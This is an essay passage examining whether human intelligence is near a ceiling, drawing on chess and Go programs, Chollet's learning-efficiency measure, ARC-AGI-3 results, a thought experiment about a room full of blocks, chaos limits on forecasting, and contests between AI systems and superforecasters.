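They then discarded most of the concepts they found. They kept one only if another AI system improved faster after seeing examples of it, and only if it contained information from AlphaZero's games that was missing from games between grandmasters. In one of the resulting puzzles, White has a strong attack on the black king, and most players would continue it by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to the first row and begins to regroup on the other side of the board. This plan is slow and relieves the pressure on Black, but it is the only one that keeps White's advantage.

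Four leading grandmasters, including world champions, tried puzzles of this kind, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new ones. They found AlphaZero's moves more often than before, and their comments suggested that they understood the plans behind them. So people can learn at least some ideas that centuries of human chess had missed.

Four players is a very small sample, and they may partly have got better at guessing what AlphaZero would do. But the main reason for caution is that the researchers wanted teachable concepts, so they threw out any that another learner couldn't pick up from examples. If AlphaZero also has ideas that no human could learn, this method would tend to remove them before a grandmaster saw them. The study therefore supports the modest claim that we can learn some of a stronger mind's ideas, but it doesn't measure what share. Learning an idea also doesn't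 mean being able to use it as well as its inventor does. The grandmasters could follow a plan when they saw it, but no human can now beat the best chess programs.

### Making the ball rounder

Chollet's argument doesn't require humans to be universal. His comparison with a ball, in posts from March 2026, treats intelligence as a ratio, which can have a maximum. He distinguished intelligence from advantages such as unlimited memory and perfect recall, which he said people can mostly get from external tools.

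The ratio comes from his 2019 paper "On the Measure of Intelligence". ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* summarises his definition as "skill-acquisition efficiency on unknown tasks". (ARC Prize is the foundation, co-founded by Chollet, that runs tests based on the definition.) Without its weights for the importance of each task and the likelihood of each course of training, the formula is

*I* = average of *GD* / (*P* + *E*).

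*GD* is generalisation difficulty, or how much of the solution the learner must supply beyond what the training shows. *P* stands for priors, the part of the solution the learner had at the start, and *E* for the relevant experience the learner receives. Chollet measures all three by the length of the shortest computer programs that would supply the missing information. Suppose two people learn an unfamiliar game with a *GD* of 0.5, both starting with a *P* of 0.2. If one needs experience of 0.3 and the other needs 0.8, their scores are 1 and 0.5. The first is twice as intelligent on this task, even if both end up playing equally well.

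Such a ratio plausibly has a maximum. A learner can't extract more information from an example than the example contains, and has to guess the rest or know it already. The Foresight Institute's post gives another argument, about computing steps instead of examples. If better programming could raise the intelligence from each step without limit, the person shuffling cards in the Chinese Room could eventually think as fast as a supercomputer, which is impossible. So there must be a best possible program for any job.

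For some tasks, we know almost exactly how close our methods are to the best possible. Sorting a million names by comparing two at a time takes at least 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case. A method that John von Neumann devised in 1945 never needs more than 19 million, so a superintelligence that sorted names this way could save less than 3 per cent of the comparisons in the worst case. But it could avoid the limit by using a different method, such as putting each name into a tray for its first letter.

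Humans could be near the maximum of Chollet's ratio and still be far from the limit of what intelligence can achieve. A heat engine working between 1,500 and 300 kelvin can turn at most 80 per cent of its heat into work. An engine at 60 per cent can therefore become at most a third more efficient, but ten such engines produce ten times the power of one. Similarly, two minds that learn equally well from each example can end up with very different abilities if one sees a thousand times as many examples.

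### The best possible predictor

In the 1960s, the American researcher Ray Solomonoff described a formally optimal method of prediction. It bases its prediction of the next item in a sequence of 0s and 1s on every computer program that could have produced the sequence so far. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, so simple explanations count for more. Programs that predict badly lose influence as the sequence goes on.

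Solomonoff proved in 1978 that this method makes only a limited amount of error, however long the sequence. Let *q* be the true probability that the next item is 1, *m* the probability the method gives it, and *K* the length in bits of the shortest program for the true rule. Then on average

total of (*m* − *q*)² over all predictions ≤ ½ *K* ln 2.

If the true rule takes 1,000 bits to write down, the total cannot exceed 347. The method could therefore be off by 0.5 at most about 1,400 times, for example by giving a probability of 0.4 to something with a true probability of 0.9. After that, all its errors would have to be smaller than 0.5.

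In the proof, the true rule is one of the programs under consideration and starts with at least 2⁻ᴷ of the total weight. Each bad prediction increases its share, on average, by an amount that depends on the size of the error. The share can't exceed the total, so it can grow by at most a factor of 2ᴷ, and the errors must eventually shrink toward zero.

Towell treats Solomonoff's method as the optimum for Chollet's ratio and accepts that humans learn from examples almost as well as anything could. His evidence is that people scored about 85 per cent on an early version of Chollet's test, well above the AI systems of the time. But outscoring those systems doesn't show how close people are to the best possible learner.

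The bound doesn't show how near humans are to the ceiling either, because it applies to an ideal predictor, Solomonoff's method, with unlimited computing. To find out, we would need to give people a long sequence produced by a known rule and compare their total error with the ideal predictor's, which nobody can calculate exactly. Solomonoff's method also isn't the best at every task. A weather forecaster who already knows how storms behave will beat it at first, because it has to learn about storms from nothing. It can't fall behind another predictor by more than a fixed amount in total, but that amount depends on the length of the program describing the other predictor. For a human brain, the amount could be billions of bits, far too many for us to learn anything from a test of a few hundred questions.

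### A test that compares people and machines

The latest version of Chollet's test measures learning efficiency directly, at least in small games. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes games played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. The player gets no instructions and has to discover what the controls do, what counts as winning, and how to win. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers considered only games that at least two of the ten had completed.

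A system's score on each level depends on how many actions it takes. If a typical successful human needs *h* actions and the system needs *a*, the level score is

*S* = (*h*/*a*)².

A system that takes ten times as many actions as the human gets 1 per cent of the credit. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that a system that takes twice as many gets only a quarter of the credit, but loses none for time spent thinking between actions. The foundation caps the credit for a level at 115 per cent, although the printed formula also squares the cap, which would allow 132 per cent. Later levels count for more, and no game can contribute more than 100 per cent.

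When the test came out in March 2026, the month of Chollet's posts, the best AI system scored 0.5 per cent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports verified results from that September. The model's score depended heavily on the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and controls what information is kept. The model scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, which carried forward only the notes the model wrote, and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness, which kept the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condensed long histories.

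OpenAI had already found the same effect in an earlier model, which scored three times as high when it kept its reasoning and condensed its history (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter even at the lowest reasoning setting, well above its best result without the adapter. Whether or not memory counts as part of intelligence, these results make it harder to dismiss as a minor advantage.

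The top of this scale is ordinary human performance, so a score of 99.9 per cent doesn't show that the machine has almost reached the limit of intelligence. A system that matched the human baseline on every level would score 100 per cent, and so would one that needed a tenth as many actions. The number of actions is more informative. With the adapter and its highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer on average. Without the cap, a level where it saved that much would score about 430 per cent.

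So typical people are well short of the limit of the task in these games. Headroom, though, is measured from the best human result, and the baseline here was the median among members of the public who finished a level on their first try, without a scratch pad. Someone unusually good at puzzles might do much better, especially with the notes that Deutsch and Chollet both think people should have. The foundation also recorded the fewest actions anyone took on each level, and estimated the fewest that a player who already knew the rules would need. We would learn more from comparing the machine with those figures than from a capped score.

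Chollet could still say that people are the more efficient learners. His formula divides by what a learner already knows, and GPT-6 Astra had been trained on a vast amount of text and other material before its first game. It also cost far more than the human players. ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed, while the near-perfect run cost $18,817, or roughly $340 per game if the set still contained 55. On these measures, humans may be much closer than the machine to the best possible value. But a person competing with the machine in an unfamiliar situation would gain little from learning more efficiently in Chollet's sense if the machine still worked out what to do in half as many moves.

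## The room full of blocks

Even a machine that learns quickly gains little where there is little to learn. The participant in the 2023 thread imagined a universe that consists of one white room with a huge pile of children's building blocks. A mouse can do nothing of note there. A chimpanzee can throw the blocks around and perhaps stack a few. A human can build towers, walls and maybe a crude house, and with enough time might find a way to light a fire or sharpen the blocks. It is hard to think of much that a superintelligent robot could do there that the human couldn't. The participant suggested that a superintelligence might fail to outwit humanity for the same reason that it can't beat a careful adult at noughts and crosses.

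The thought experiment shows that in a small enough environment, some mind will do the task as well as it can be done, and any smarter mind will get the same result. Anyone who expects more intelligence to bring more power on Earth therefore has to identify some way the Earth differs from the room.

A little notation helps to find the difference. A policy is a complete rule for what to do in every situation that might arise. Let *V*(*π*) be the average result of policy *π*, in a given environment and with a given goal. If *π*\* is the best possible policy and *π*ₕ is the best human's, then

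headroom = *V*(*π*\*) − *V*(*π*ₕ).

Suppose the room holds ten blocks and the goal is to stack as many as possible. The chimpanzee stacks three, seven short of the limit. The human stacks all ten, which leaves no headroom, so the robot can't do better. But this result depends on the goal and the surroundings as much as on the human, and changing either can create headroom.

### From noughts and crosses to Go

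Games are a good place to measure headroom because the rules fix both the surroundings and the goal.

| Game | Possible positions | Result of perfect play | The best humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noughts and crosses | 5,478 | draw | never need to lose |
| Draughts | 5 × 10²⁰ | draw | lost very rarely |
| Chess | 10⁴⁰ to 10⁵⁰ | unknown, probably a draw | far below the best programs |
| Go | 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ | unknown | far below the best programs |

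Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, according to System Source Computer Museum, and far fewer if we ignore rotations and reflections. In 1978 Danny Hillis and Brian Silverman built a machine that plays it from about 10,000 wooden Tinkertoy parts and some fishing line. In a letter quoted in Computer History Museum's *Original Tinkertoy Computer*, Hillis says the machine never loses, though someone has to keep tightening the line. An electronic computer had worked out the moves in advance, so the machine could hold any opponent, however intelligent, to a draw.

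Even in this game, there is more to playing well than not losing. A player who starts in the centre or a corner can always get at least a draw, but the corner is better against someone who replies at random. Seven of the eight replies to a corner opening lose against good play, compared with four of the eight replies to a centre opening. A player who knows that the opponent is a beginner will therefore start in the corner. The best possible result depends on the opponent, and a policy that is optimal against a perfect player may miss chances to beat a weak one.

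Draughts has about a hundred million billion times as many positions, and Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) proved in *Checkers Is Solved* that it too is a draw. Their programs worked backwards from the end of the game, finding the result of every position with one piece on the board, then two, and so on up to ten, 39 trillion positions in all. Other programs searched forwards from the opening until they reached positions with known results. A proof that a player can draw needs only one good answer to each of the opponent's moves, so the programs had to examine fewer than one position in a million.

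Discover's *the next jump in artificial intelligence* claims that the program has run through every possible arrangement of the board, but the proof only gives a way never to lose from the starting position. It doesn't give the result of every position, and it may not contain the winning reply if the opponent blunders.

Draughts is the best case for the argument about ceilings, because one person came very close to the limit of a large and difficult game. Marion Tinsley lost only three games between 1950 and 1991. His human opponents probably failed to exploit some of his mistakes, so his record slightly overstates how well he played. But he still beat the program Chinook in their 1992 world title match, with four wins, two losses and 33 draws. By 1996, according to Schaeffer and colleagues, Chinook was much stronger than any human. Even then, its only possible advantage over someone like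 Tinsley was to win an occasional game that he should have drawn.

In chess the gap is much wider. Chess ratings turn a difference between two players into a prediction. If one player is *D* points below the other, and a win counts 1 and a draw ½, the weaker player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400)).

Magnus Carlsen led the human rating list in May 2026 with 2,840 points, according to *Sindarov Rises To No. 5, Erdogmus Becomes Youngest-Ever 2700* (2026). On the chess programmer Ed Schröder's rating list for programs, Obsidian 16 was in fifth place with 3,722 (Schröder, *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List*, 2026). The 882-point difference gives Carlsen an expected score of 0.006 per game, equivalent to one draw and no wins in about 80 games.

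That figure is inexact because people earn their ratings against people and programs earn theirs against programs. Adding 300 points to every program's rating would not change any prediction about games between programs, but it would widen the apparent gap to Carlsen by 300 points. Rating lists for programs also differ. CCRL (2026), a group of volunteers who test chess programs, put Stockfish 18 at 4,103 on its list for a variant with shuffled starting positions. Taken literally, that rating means Carlsen would draw about one game in 700. If Schröder's list instead overrates Obsidian by 300 points compared with humans, Carlsen would draw one game in 15. In both cases he would lose nearly all the games. No world champion has played a serious match against a leading program on equal terms since 2006, when Vladimir Kramnik lost to Deep Fritz by four points to two.

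The programs may be near a ceiling of their own. Schröder (2026), in *Diary STC rating list*, tested the latest Stockfish in 27,000 games against other programs, and 16,705 were draws. Another participant in the 2023 thread had taken frequent draws between programs as a sign that the highest possible chess rating is about 3,600. We should expect many draws if perfect play leads to a draw and the programs are nearly perfect. But two players with the same blind spot will also draw, because neither punishes the other's mistake. And Stockfish beat Obsidian in 809 of their 3,000 games and lost only 185, so it was still better than a program roughly 900 points above the best human. Even if today's programs are near the highest possible rating, humans are far below it.

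In Go, we can also see what happened to human players after a machine passed them. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, taking the first 60 moves of each game. KataGo, a strong Go program, estimated the player's chance of winning after each move and after the move it would have chosen. If KataGo's move gave a 55 per cent chance and the professional's gave 52, the professional's move scored 97 out of 100.

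The professionals' scores barely rose for 66 years. They rose sharply after DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016 and strong programs became available soon afterwards. Ordinary moves improved by about 0.6 points on average. Against an opponent who hadn't improved, a player who gained that much on each of thirty moves would have a chance of winning about 18 percentage points higher by move 60. Original moves, meaning those that took a game into a sequence nobody had recorded before, improved by nearly twice as much. They had been 0.6 points worse than other moves before the programs arrived, and were only 0.1 points worse afterwards.

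Players may have memorised the programs' moves. To test this, Shin and colleagues removed the 40 per cent of moves that matched KataGo's choice, and the quality of the remaining moves showed a similar rise. Quality also rose between moves 21 and 50, by which time almost every game had reached a position that nobody had seen before. Players could still be imitating a program's general style, and the study has no comparison group of professionals without programs. But quality had been flat for 66 years until the programs arrived, so another cause for the rise seems unlikely.

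KataGo isn't a perfect judge, either. In 2023 an American amateur, Kellin Pelrine, beat it in 14 games out of 15 with a trick that another program had discovered, so perfect play must be stronger still. Professionals had stopped improving well short of the limit of Go, though an observer in 2015 could have mistaken their long plateau for that limit. They started improving again when they had something better to learn from.

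### Counting the buildings

In the table of games, headroom grows with the number of positions, but having many positions isn't enough to create it. Schaeffer and colleagues distinguish the number of positions in a game from the difficulty of choosing the right move. In the game of Nim, two players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. With twenty heaps of up to a thousand counters each, there are about 10⁶⁰ positions, more than in chess. But in 1901 the mathematician Charles Bouton found a rule, based on writing the heap sizes in binary, that always gives the right move and is short enough for a schoolchild to learn.

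The same caution applies to the blocks. Suppose they are standard LEGO bricks, with eight studs in two rows of four. *On the entropy of LEGO* (Durhuus and Eilers, 2005) reports that six of them, ignoring colour, fit together in 915,103,765 ways. For decades LEGO had given the figure as 102,981,500, which counts only towers with one brick on each level. One brick can sit on another in 46 ways, 21 with the bricks parallel and 25 with one turned sideways, so stacking five more bricks on the first gives 46⁵ towers. Nearly all of these are counted twice, once facing each way, so halving the number gives about 103 million. Mikkel Abrahamsen, a high-school student, independently reached the full total of 915,103,765 using his own method (University of Copenhagen, *A LEGO Counting problem*).

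*Efficient counting of 2 x 4 LEGO brick buildings* (Eilers, 2026) gives the number of arrangements of eleven bricks as 8,364,925,094,730,088,313. From six bricks to eleven, each extra brick multiplies the total by about 98 on average. At that rate, thirty bricks would have more arrangements than chess has positions, and a huge pile has far more than thirty bricks.

The number of possible buildings overstates how much there is to achieve in the room, because it counts every different shape, including buildings that would fall over. If the goal is height, the 915 million six-brick buildings produce only five different results, because each has between two and six levels. About 103 million of them reach the maximum of six levels, and a small child can build one of those in a minute.

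Even when good arrangements are rare, intelligence may not help. Only one of a lock's million combinations opens it, but if a wrong guess gives no clue, a genius can only try them one by one like everyone else. Intelligence helps most when good arrangements are rare and there is some way to work out which ones they are.

Plain blocks do offer goals of this sort. One is to make a stack lean out as far as possible over the edge of a table. The textbook answer puts one block on each level, with each block sticking out a little beyond the one below. With *n* blocks of length 1, the stack reaches

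½ (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*)

beyond the edge. The total grows so slowly that a million blocks reach only about 7 lengths. Mathematicians had known this stack since the nineteenth century, and many believed it was the best possible. In 2006 Mike Paterson and Uri Zwick showed that it isn't even close. If some blocks serve as counterweights, the reach grows with the cube root of *n*, and a million blocks can reach about 57 lengths. The textbook answer already fails with three blocks. It reaches 11/12 of a length, but a block half over the edge with the other two side by side on top of it reaches a full length.

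Defenders of a ceiling can fairly point out that humans found the better stack. Paterson, Zwick and three colleagues later proved that no stack can beat it by more than a constant factor, so people now know roughly where the limit is on this task. But for over a century, people who imagined a room full of blocks would have put that limit in the wrong place. When we picture the robot having nothing left to do, we are considering only the things humans have thought of doing with blocks.

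Better thinking has sped up even the counting of the buildings. Matthias Simon needed 19 months on one or two laptops to count those with ten bricks. Eilers's newer method counts them on one laptop in 39 hours, about 350 times faster. Eilers credits AI models, chiefly Anthropic's Claude, with substantial help, including on the method itself.

### Blocks that burn, blocks that calculate

The participant allowed the human to light a fire and sharpen the blocks, which makes much more possible. If the blocks burn, they are made of wood or something like it, and the room has air. Heating wood without air produces charcoal, tar, acetic acid and methanol, a flammable alcohol. With stronger acids, chemists can turn the cellulose in wood into sugar, which the human could use as food. Someone who can carve the blocks can also make wedges, wheels, screws and gears, and use them to make finer tools.

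It is then much less clear that a human would do nearly as well as the robot. People had fire for hundreds of thousands of years before they had chemistry. A person alone in the room would probably die before getting from fire to chemistry, while a robot that reasoned well from a few experiments might get much further. The room would still severely limit what the robot could do, since wood contains hardly any metal and no amount of thought will supply it. But real blocks are also a stock of chemicals and energy, and the room as first described seems exhausted because we think of them as shapes to stack.

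Blocks can also calculate if someone stands them on end like dominoes. *The Domino Computer* (2012), by a member of the team that built one in Manchester, explains how. A row of dominoes acts as a wire that carries a signal by falling. If two rows run into one, the last domino falls when either row does, which makes an OR gate. A NOT gate is harder because one signal has to stop another. *domino computation* (2007) describes a smaller machine in which a sideways domino blocks the signal. A few such gates together can add two binary digits, and a chain of adders can add longer numbers if each starts only after the carried digit arrives from the one before. The Manchester team delayed the signal that starts each adder by sending it along a long, winding route.

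Their machine used about 10,000 dominoes to add two numbers from 0 to 7, and somebody had to stand them all up again before it could do another sum. At one second per domino, resetting it would take nearly three hours. A robot that could do the sum in its head would gain nothing from such a computer, so being able to compute with blocks isn't enough to make the room interesting. The robot could gain from a computer built from the same wood at the scale of molecules, if anyone could build one. As with hands, what matter can do depends heavily on how finely someone can arrange it.

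The occupants of the room can also use the blocks to do mathematics, because a row of blocks, some standing and some lying flat, can record any message. They would never run out of theorems to prove. If the goal is to prove as many interesting theorems as possible, *V* has no maximum and the headroom has no finite value. A better mathematician would keep getting further ahead as long as there were blocks to write with.

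A theorem may be worth little in a universe without bridges or medicines, but then the room offers little to achieve because we have decided that only certain things count. The thought experiment doesn't specify the robot's goal. If the robot wants a tall tower, it will soon match the human and stop, but if it wants to understand prime numbers, the room hardly limits it.

### A second player

Everyone in the room so far has been alone, but the worry about superintelligence is mostly about a contest. Even with a single block, a contest can create headroom. One player hides the block in one hand, and the other guesses which hand. A player who chooses by tossing a coin will win half the time on average against anyone, however intelligent. But people choosing for themselves fall into patterns. In the early 1950s, David Hagelbarger of Bell Labs built a simple machine to play a similar guessing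 game. It looked for patterns in people's choices and won more than half of its rounds against them.

With two players, we can write the result as *V*(*π*, *σ*), where *σ* is the other player's policy. In 1928 John von Neumann proved that every finite game between two players with exactly opposed interests has a value that each player can secure. The coin toss secures an even chance in the guessing game, and careful play secures a draw in noughts and crosses. When the participant hopes that a superintelligence couldn't outwit humanity, they are hoping that humans have a similar safe policy in the real world.

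That hope requires much more than the theorem provides. A safe policy may exist without anyone knowing it. Von Neumann's theorem applies to chess, for example, but doesn't show which move to play next. Draughts players in Tinsley's day also lacked a known safe policy, and Schaeffer's team took 18 years to find one. A safe policy may also guarantee only a poor result, if the game favours the other side. And the theorem assumes fixed rules and two players. In a war or a business rivalry, the parties can invent new moves, and third parties can change sides.

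Still, humans could start with an advantage that the chess ratings don't reflect. They now control the factories, the armies and the electricity supply. If the strongest chess program played without its queen, Carlsen would probably beat it in a slow game. A large enough head start can outweigh a large difference in skill, at least until the weaker player loses it through repeated mistakes.

### What makes an environment like the room

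The number of useful states in an environment matters more than the total number. Intelligence can help much more in one environment than in another with equally many states, depending on how many outcomes are better than those humans already reach and whether thinking helps to find them. Six bricks can't make a tower taller than six levels, however many ways there are to arrange them. A few dozen atoms can be arranged into an astronomical number of molecules, some of which kill bacteria while others relieve pain, and chemists can't tell at a glance which is which. In some large environments, though, skill helps little because their behaviour is too unpredictable, as with a fair roulette wheel.

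An environment can also grow when someone makes a new tool. Chess never does, since no sequence of moves will give a player a seventh type of piece or a ninth row. Sand looked like building material until people melted it into glass. They made the glass into lenses, saw microbes through them, and learned that microbes caused diseases they had blamed on bad air. At each step, a list of everything worth doing with sand would soon have been out of date. What remains possible in such an environment depends on discoveries nobody has made yet, so we can infer little about it from the possibilities people see now.

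Opponents can also make a result that was once good enough inadequate. For centuries, a cipher that replaced each letter with another was good enough to hide a message. Then Arab scholars noticed that some letters are more common than others, and the cipher became almost worthless to anyone whose rivals had read their work. Someone stacking blocks for height has no opponent and can stop after building the tallest possible tower. But a government that wants to keep its messages secret has to think at least as well as whoever is trying to read them, and a smarter opponent raises that standard even if nothing else changes.

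## Tasks that skill cannot perfect

Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, a post for AI Impacts, that some things people care about are too unpredictable for any mind to forecast well, like a roulette wheel. They focus on forecasting because they expect a superintelligence to be unusually good at it, which makes a limit there more surprising.

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew where everything in nature was and what forces were acting on it. Such an intellect would see the future as clearly as the past. Heninger and Johnson answer that nobody can measure everything exactly, and that in some systems even a tiny measurement error soon ruins the forecast.

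### Errors that double

Such systems are called chaotic. A small error in measuring the starting state grows exponentially, so if the error is *e*₀ at first and doubles every *D* days, after *t* days it is

*e*(*t*) = *e*₀ × 2^(*t*/*D*).

If the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches *E*, it is useful for

*T* = *D* × log₂(*E*/*e*₀) days.

Suppose the error in a temperature forecast doubles every day and a half, which is probably about right. Meteorologists measure today's temperature to within 0.05 degrees, and the forecast is useless once it is wrong by 5 degrees. The error grows by that factor of a hundred in ten days. Each further ten days requires measurements a hundred times more accurate, so meteorologists would need a starting error of 0.0005 degrees to forecast 20 days ahead and 0.000005 degrees to forecast 30 days ahead.

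Real weather is probably less predictable than this formula implies. The formula allows a useful forecast for any date if the measurements are good enough. But errors about small things, such as single clouds, grow much faster than errors about large storms. Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist and pioneer of chaos theory, argued in 1969 that each improvement in the measurements might therefore extend forecasts by less than the last, and that there may be a date beyond which no improvement helps.

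Heninger and Johnson write that after about ten days, weather simulations do worse than quoting the usual weather for the time of year. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* says that chaos makes forecasts random at about 15 days. If both figures are right, perfect skill would add only about five days of useful forecasts. Within that limit, DeepMind's GraphCast, a program trained on four decades of weather records, beat the leading European simulation in 2023 on about 90 per cent of measures in forecasts of up to ten days.

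Heninger and Johnson conclude that intelligence has diminishing returns in systems we can prove are chaotic, because an agent can't base plans on behavior it can't predict. In the temperature example, a mind that made the starting error a thousand times smaller would extend the forecast from 10 days to 25.

Heninger and Johnson qualify this in several ways. In many chaotic systems, the averages are predictable even though the details aren't. For example, July in London will probably be warmer than January, though nobody can say whether it will rain there on a given day next March. A superintelligence might also find patterns in these systems that humans have missed. In other systems, the averages change unpredictably too. They also say that there are undoubtedly many tasks with plenty of room to outperform humans.

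An agent can also sometimes achieve its goals despite limits on prediction. People who can't forecast next month's storms can still build roofs that survive them. An agent that can keep measuring a chaotic system and correcting its course may even benefit from the chaos, because small pushes have large effects. NASA used this to send an old satellite past the Moon several times and on to a comet, which the satellite reached in 1985 using very little fuel.

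Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain probably makes some important human behaviour unpredictable, which would make people harder to manipulate. Single nerve cells can behave chaotically, but nobody knows how much this affects the brain as a whole. Unpredictability might well be a serious obstacle to manipulating one particular person. But an advertiser who wins over three people in ten can make a profit without knowing in advance which three.

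### What a perfect forecaster would score

Elections and wars are harder to analyse than weather because nobody has equations for them, but small causes can still affect them greatly. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes. A confusing ballot paper in one county may have lost his opponent more votes than that, and no forecaster could have known this a year earlier.

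Forecasters therefore give probabilities, and often grade them with a score that the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. The Brier score is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose an event has a true chance of 70 per cent. A perfect forecaster says 0.7 and scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, so the expected score is

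0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.

Someone who says 60 per cent expects 0.22, and someone who knows nothing and says 50 per cent expects 0.25. In general, if the true chance is *q* and the forecast is *p*,

expected score = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

With the data available, no amount of skill can reduce the expected error below *q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the event's probability given those data. A forecaster who says *p* instead adds (*p* − *q*)². Because this is a square, small mistakes add very little, so extra skill improves the score little near the limit. If *q* is 70 per cent, moving the forecast from 50 to 60 per cent improves the expected score by 0.03, but moving from 60 to 70 improves it by only 0.01.

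Luck can easily hide a difference of 0.01. Whenever the event doesn't happen, the perfect forecaster scores worse than the one who said 60 per cent. The two forecasters would have to forecast about 340 such events before the expected gap between their average scores was twice its standard error, a measure of how much the gap varies by chance.

A difference this small can still be worth a lot of money. Suppose a market sells a ticket for 60 cents that pays a dollar if an event happens, and a bettor knows the true chance is 70 per cent. She bets on a hundred such events in turn, each time staking a quarter of the money she has. If 70 of them happen, she finishes with more than eight times what she started with.

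Irreducible error also depends on what the forecaster knows, so a mind that is better at finding information can lower it. Suppose each of a large group of events seems to have a 70 per cent chance. The best possible average score is then expected to be 0.21. Someone who has read more documents might discover that half of the events really have a 95 per cent chance and the other half 45 per cent. That knowledge would lower the best expected score to about 0.15, which could not be achieved by thinking harder about the original data.

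### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use the idea of irreducible error to predict how far AI can surpass humans. They accept that machines far outperform people at chess, where both players can see the whole board, but attribute this to speed. They think speed is irrelevant in most areas and that AI will outperform humans by so much in few real tasks. In many other tasks, they say, irreducible error is high and "human performance is essentially near that limit."

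Their two examples are forecasting and persuasion. They predict that AI won't "meaningfully outperform" trained people at predicting elections and other geopolitical events, above all when those people work in teams and have "simple automated tools" to help them. They make the same prediction about talking people into doing things that go against their own interests.

The conditions of the predictions matter, because a machine that beats the public or a lone expert hasn't beaten a trained team, and changing someone's opinion is different from getting them to harm themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the predictions need to be more precise, because they haven't decided how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as limited patience. They also don't define *meaningfully* with a number. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, says the predictions about forecasting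 and persuasion have already been falsified or soon will be.

### Machines against expert forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench to test how well AI systems predict future events. It compares their forecasts with those of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Some questions are about statistics such as share prices. Others come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and from similar forecasting sites.

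In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported an average Brier score of 0.101 for the best AI model and 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). By July 2026, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. If the leading system, from Cassi AI, were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41 per cent of the time. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions.

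On market questions, Cassi's system led the superforecasters by only one point on a scale where 100 is perfect foresight. *The Copier Line*, by the pseudonymous Dominus (2026), compared the forecasters with someone who simply copies the market price. Copying the price scored 70.93, the superforecasters scored 75.60 and Cassi's system scored 76.60. Because some of the 527 forecasters tested would do well by luck, Dominus allowed for the number tested and found that none had reliably beaten the price.

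In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, criticized the comparison. The superforecasters had made their predictions in July 2024, mostly alone and rarely updating them, whereas they normally work in teams and update often. The institute had to estimate how they would have done on later questions, and it acknowledges that such estimates become less reliable over time. Good Judgment has an obvious interest in the result, but its point about teams matters because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is mainly about teams.

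The forecasting site Metaculus provides a fairer test of a team. In early 2026 it asked ten of its best forecasters, whom it calls Pros, about 99 events, and combined their answers. They had three days for each question and could discuss it. Metaculus also combined the answers of ten AI systems, chosen for their results on other questions. It scored the machines against the humans on each event with

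100 × ln(machines' probability for what happened / humans' probability).

Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports a narrow loss for the machines, with an average score of −1.25 against the humans. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −4.87 to 2.37, so either team may really have been better. On yes-or-no questions, a score of −1.25 would mean that the machines typically gave the actual outcome about 1 per cent less probability than the humans did, such as 69.1 per cent instead of 70. In the second quarter of 2025 the score was −20.03, equivalent to about 18 per cent less. Scored individually, nine of the ten Pros beat every machine.

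AI systems did better in the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, an open contest with hundreds of entrants. They came first, second and fifth, while humans came third and fourth. It was the first time an AI had won. But Hindustan Times notes that the human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best, and they compete as individuals. The rankings also don't show how large the margins were. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* observes that a Cup has only about fifty questions and involves a lot of luck. In the spring Cup, humans took the first two places and an AI came third.

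None of this contradicts the prediction as worded. ForecastBench compares machines with individual superforecasters from 2024, the Pros as a team narrowly beat the machines, and the Cup winner beat an open field. The questions also ranged well beyond geopolitics, to subjects such as petrol prices and Tesla deliveries. Yet the machines have caught up so quickly that the prediction looks much less safe than it did in 2025. If humans are near the limit, the machines should stop improving at about the human level; otherwise they should soon pull ahead, and we can't tell which will happen from a single narrow defeat.

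A purely human team is also getting harder to define. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a summary of research by Metaculus and others, cites an experiment in which 991 people forecast 24 to 28 per cent more accurately with an AI assistant. If such assistants count as "simple automated tools", the human side will get stronger whenever the machines do, and a tie would show little about unaided human judgement.

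### How far forecasters are from the limit

The superforecasters scored 0.081, and even perfect foresight could only reduce that to zero. If every event on the test had a true chance of 91 per cent, a forecaster who knew those chances exactly would also score about 0.08, so the superforecasters would have no room to improve. If most of the events were close to certain for someone who understood them properly, better forecasting could remove nearly all of the 0.081. Each event happens only once, so nobody can measure its true chance directly.

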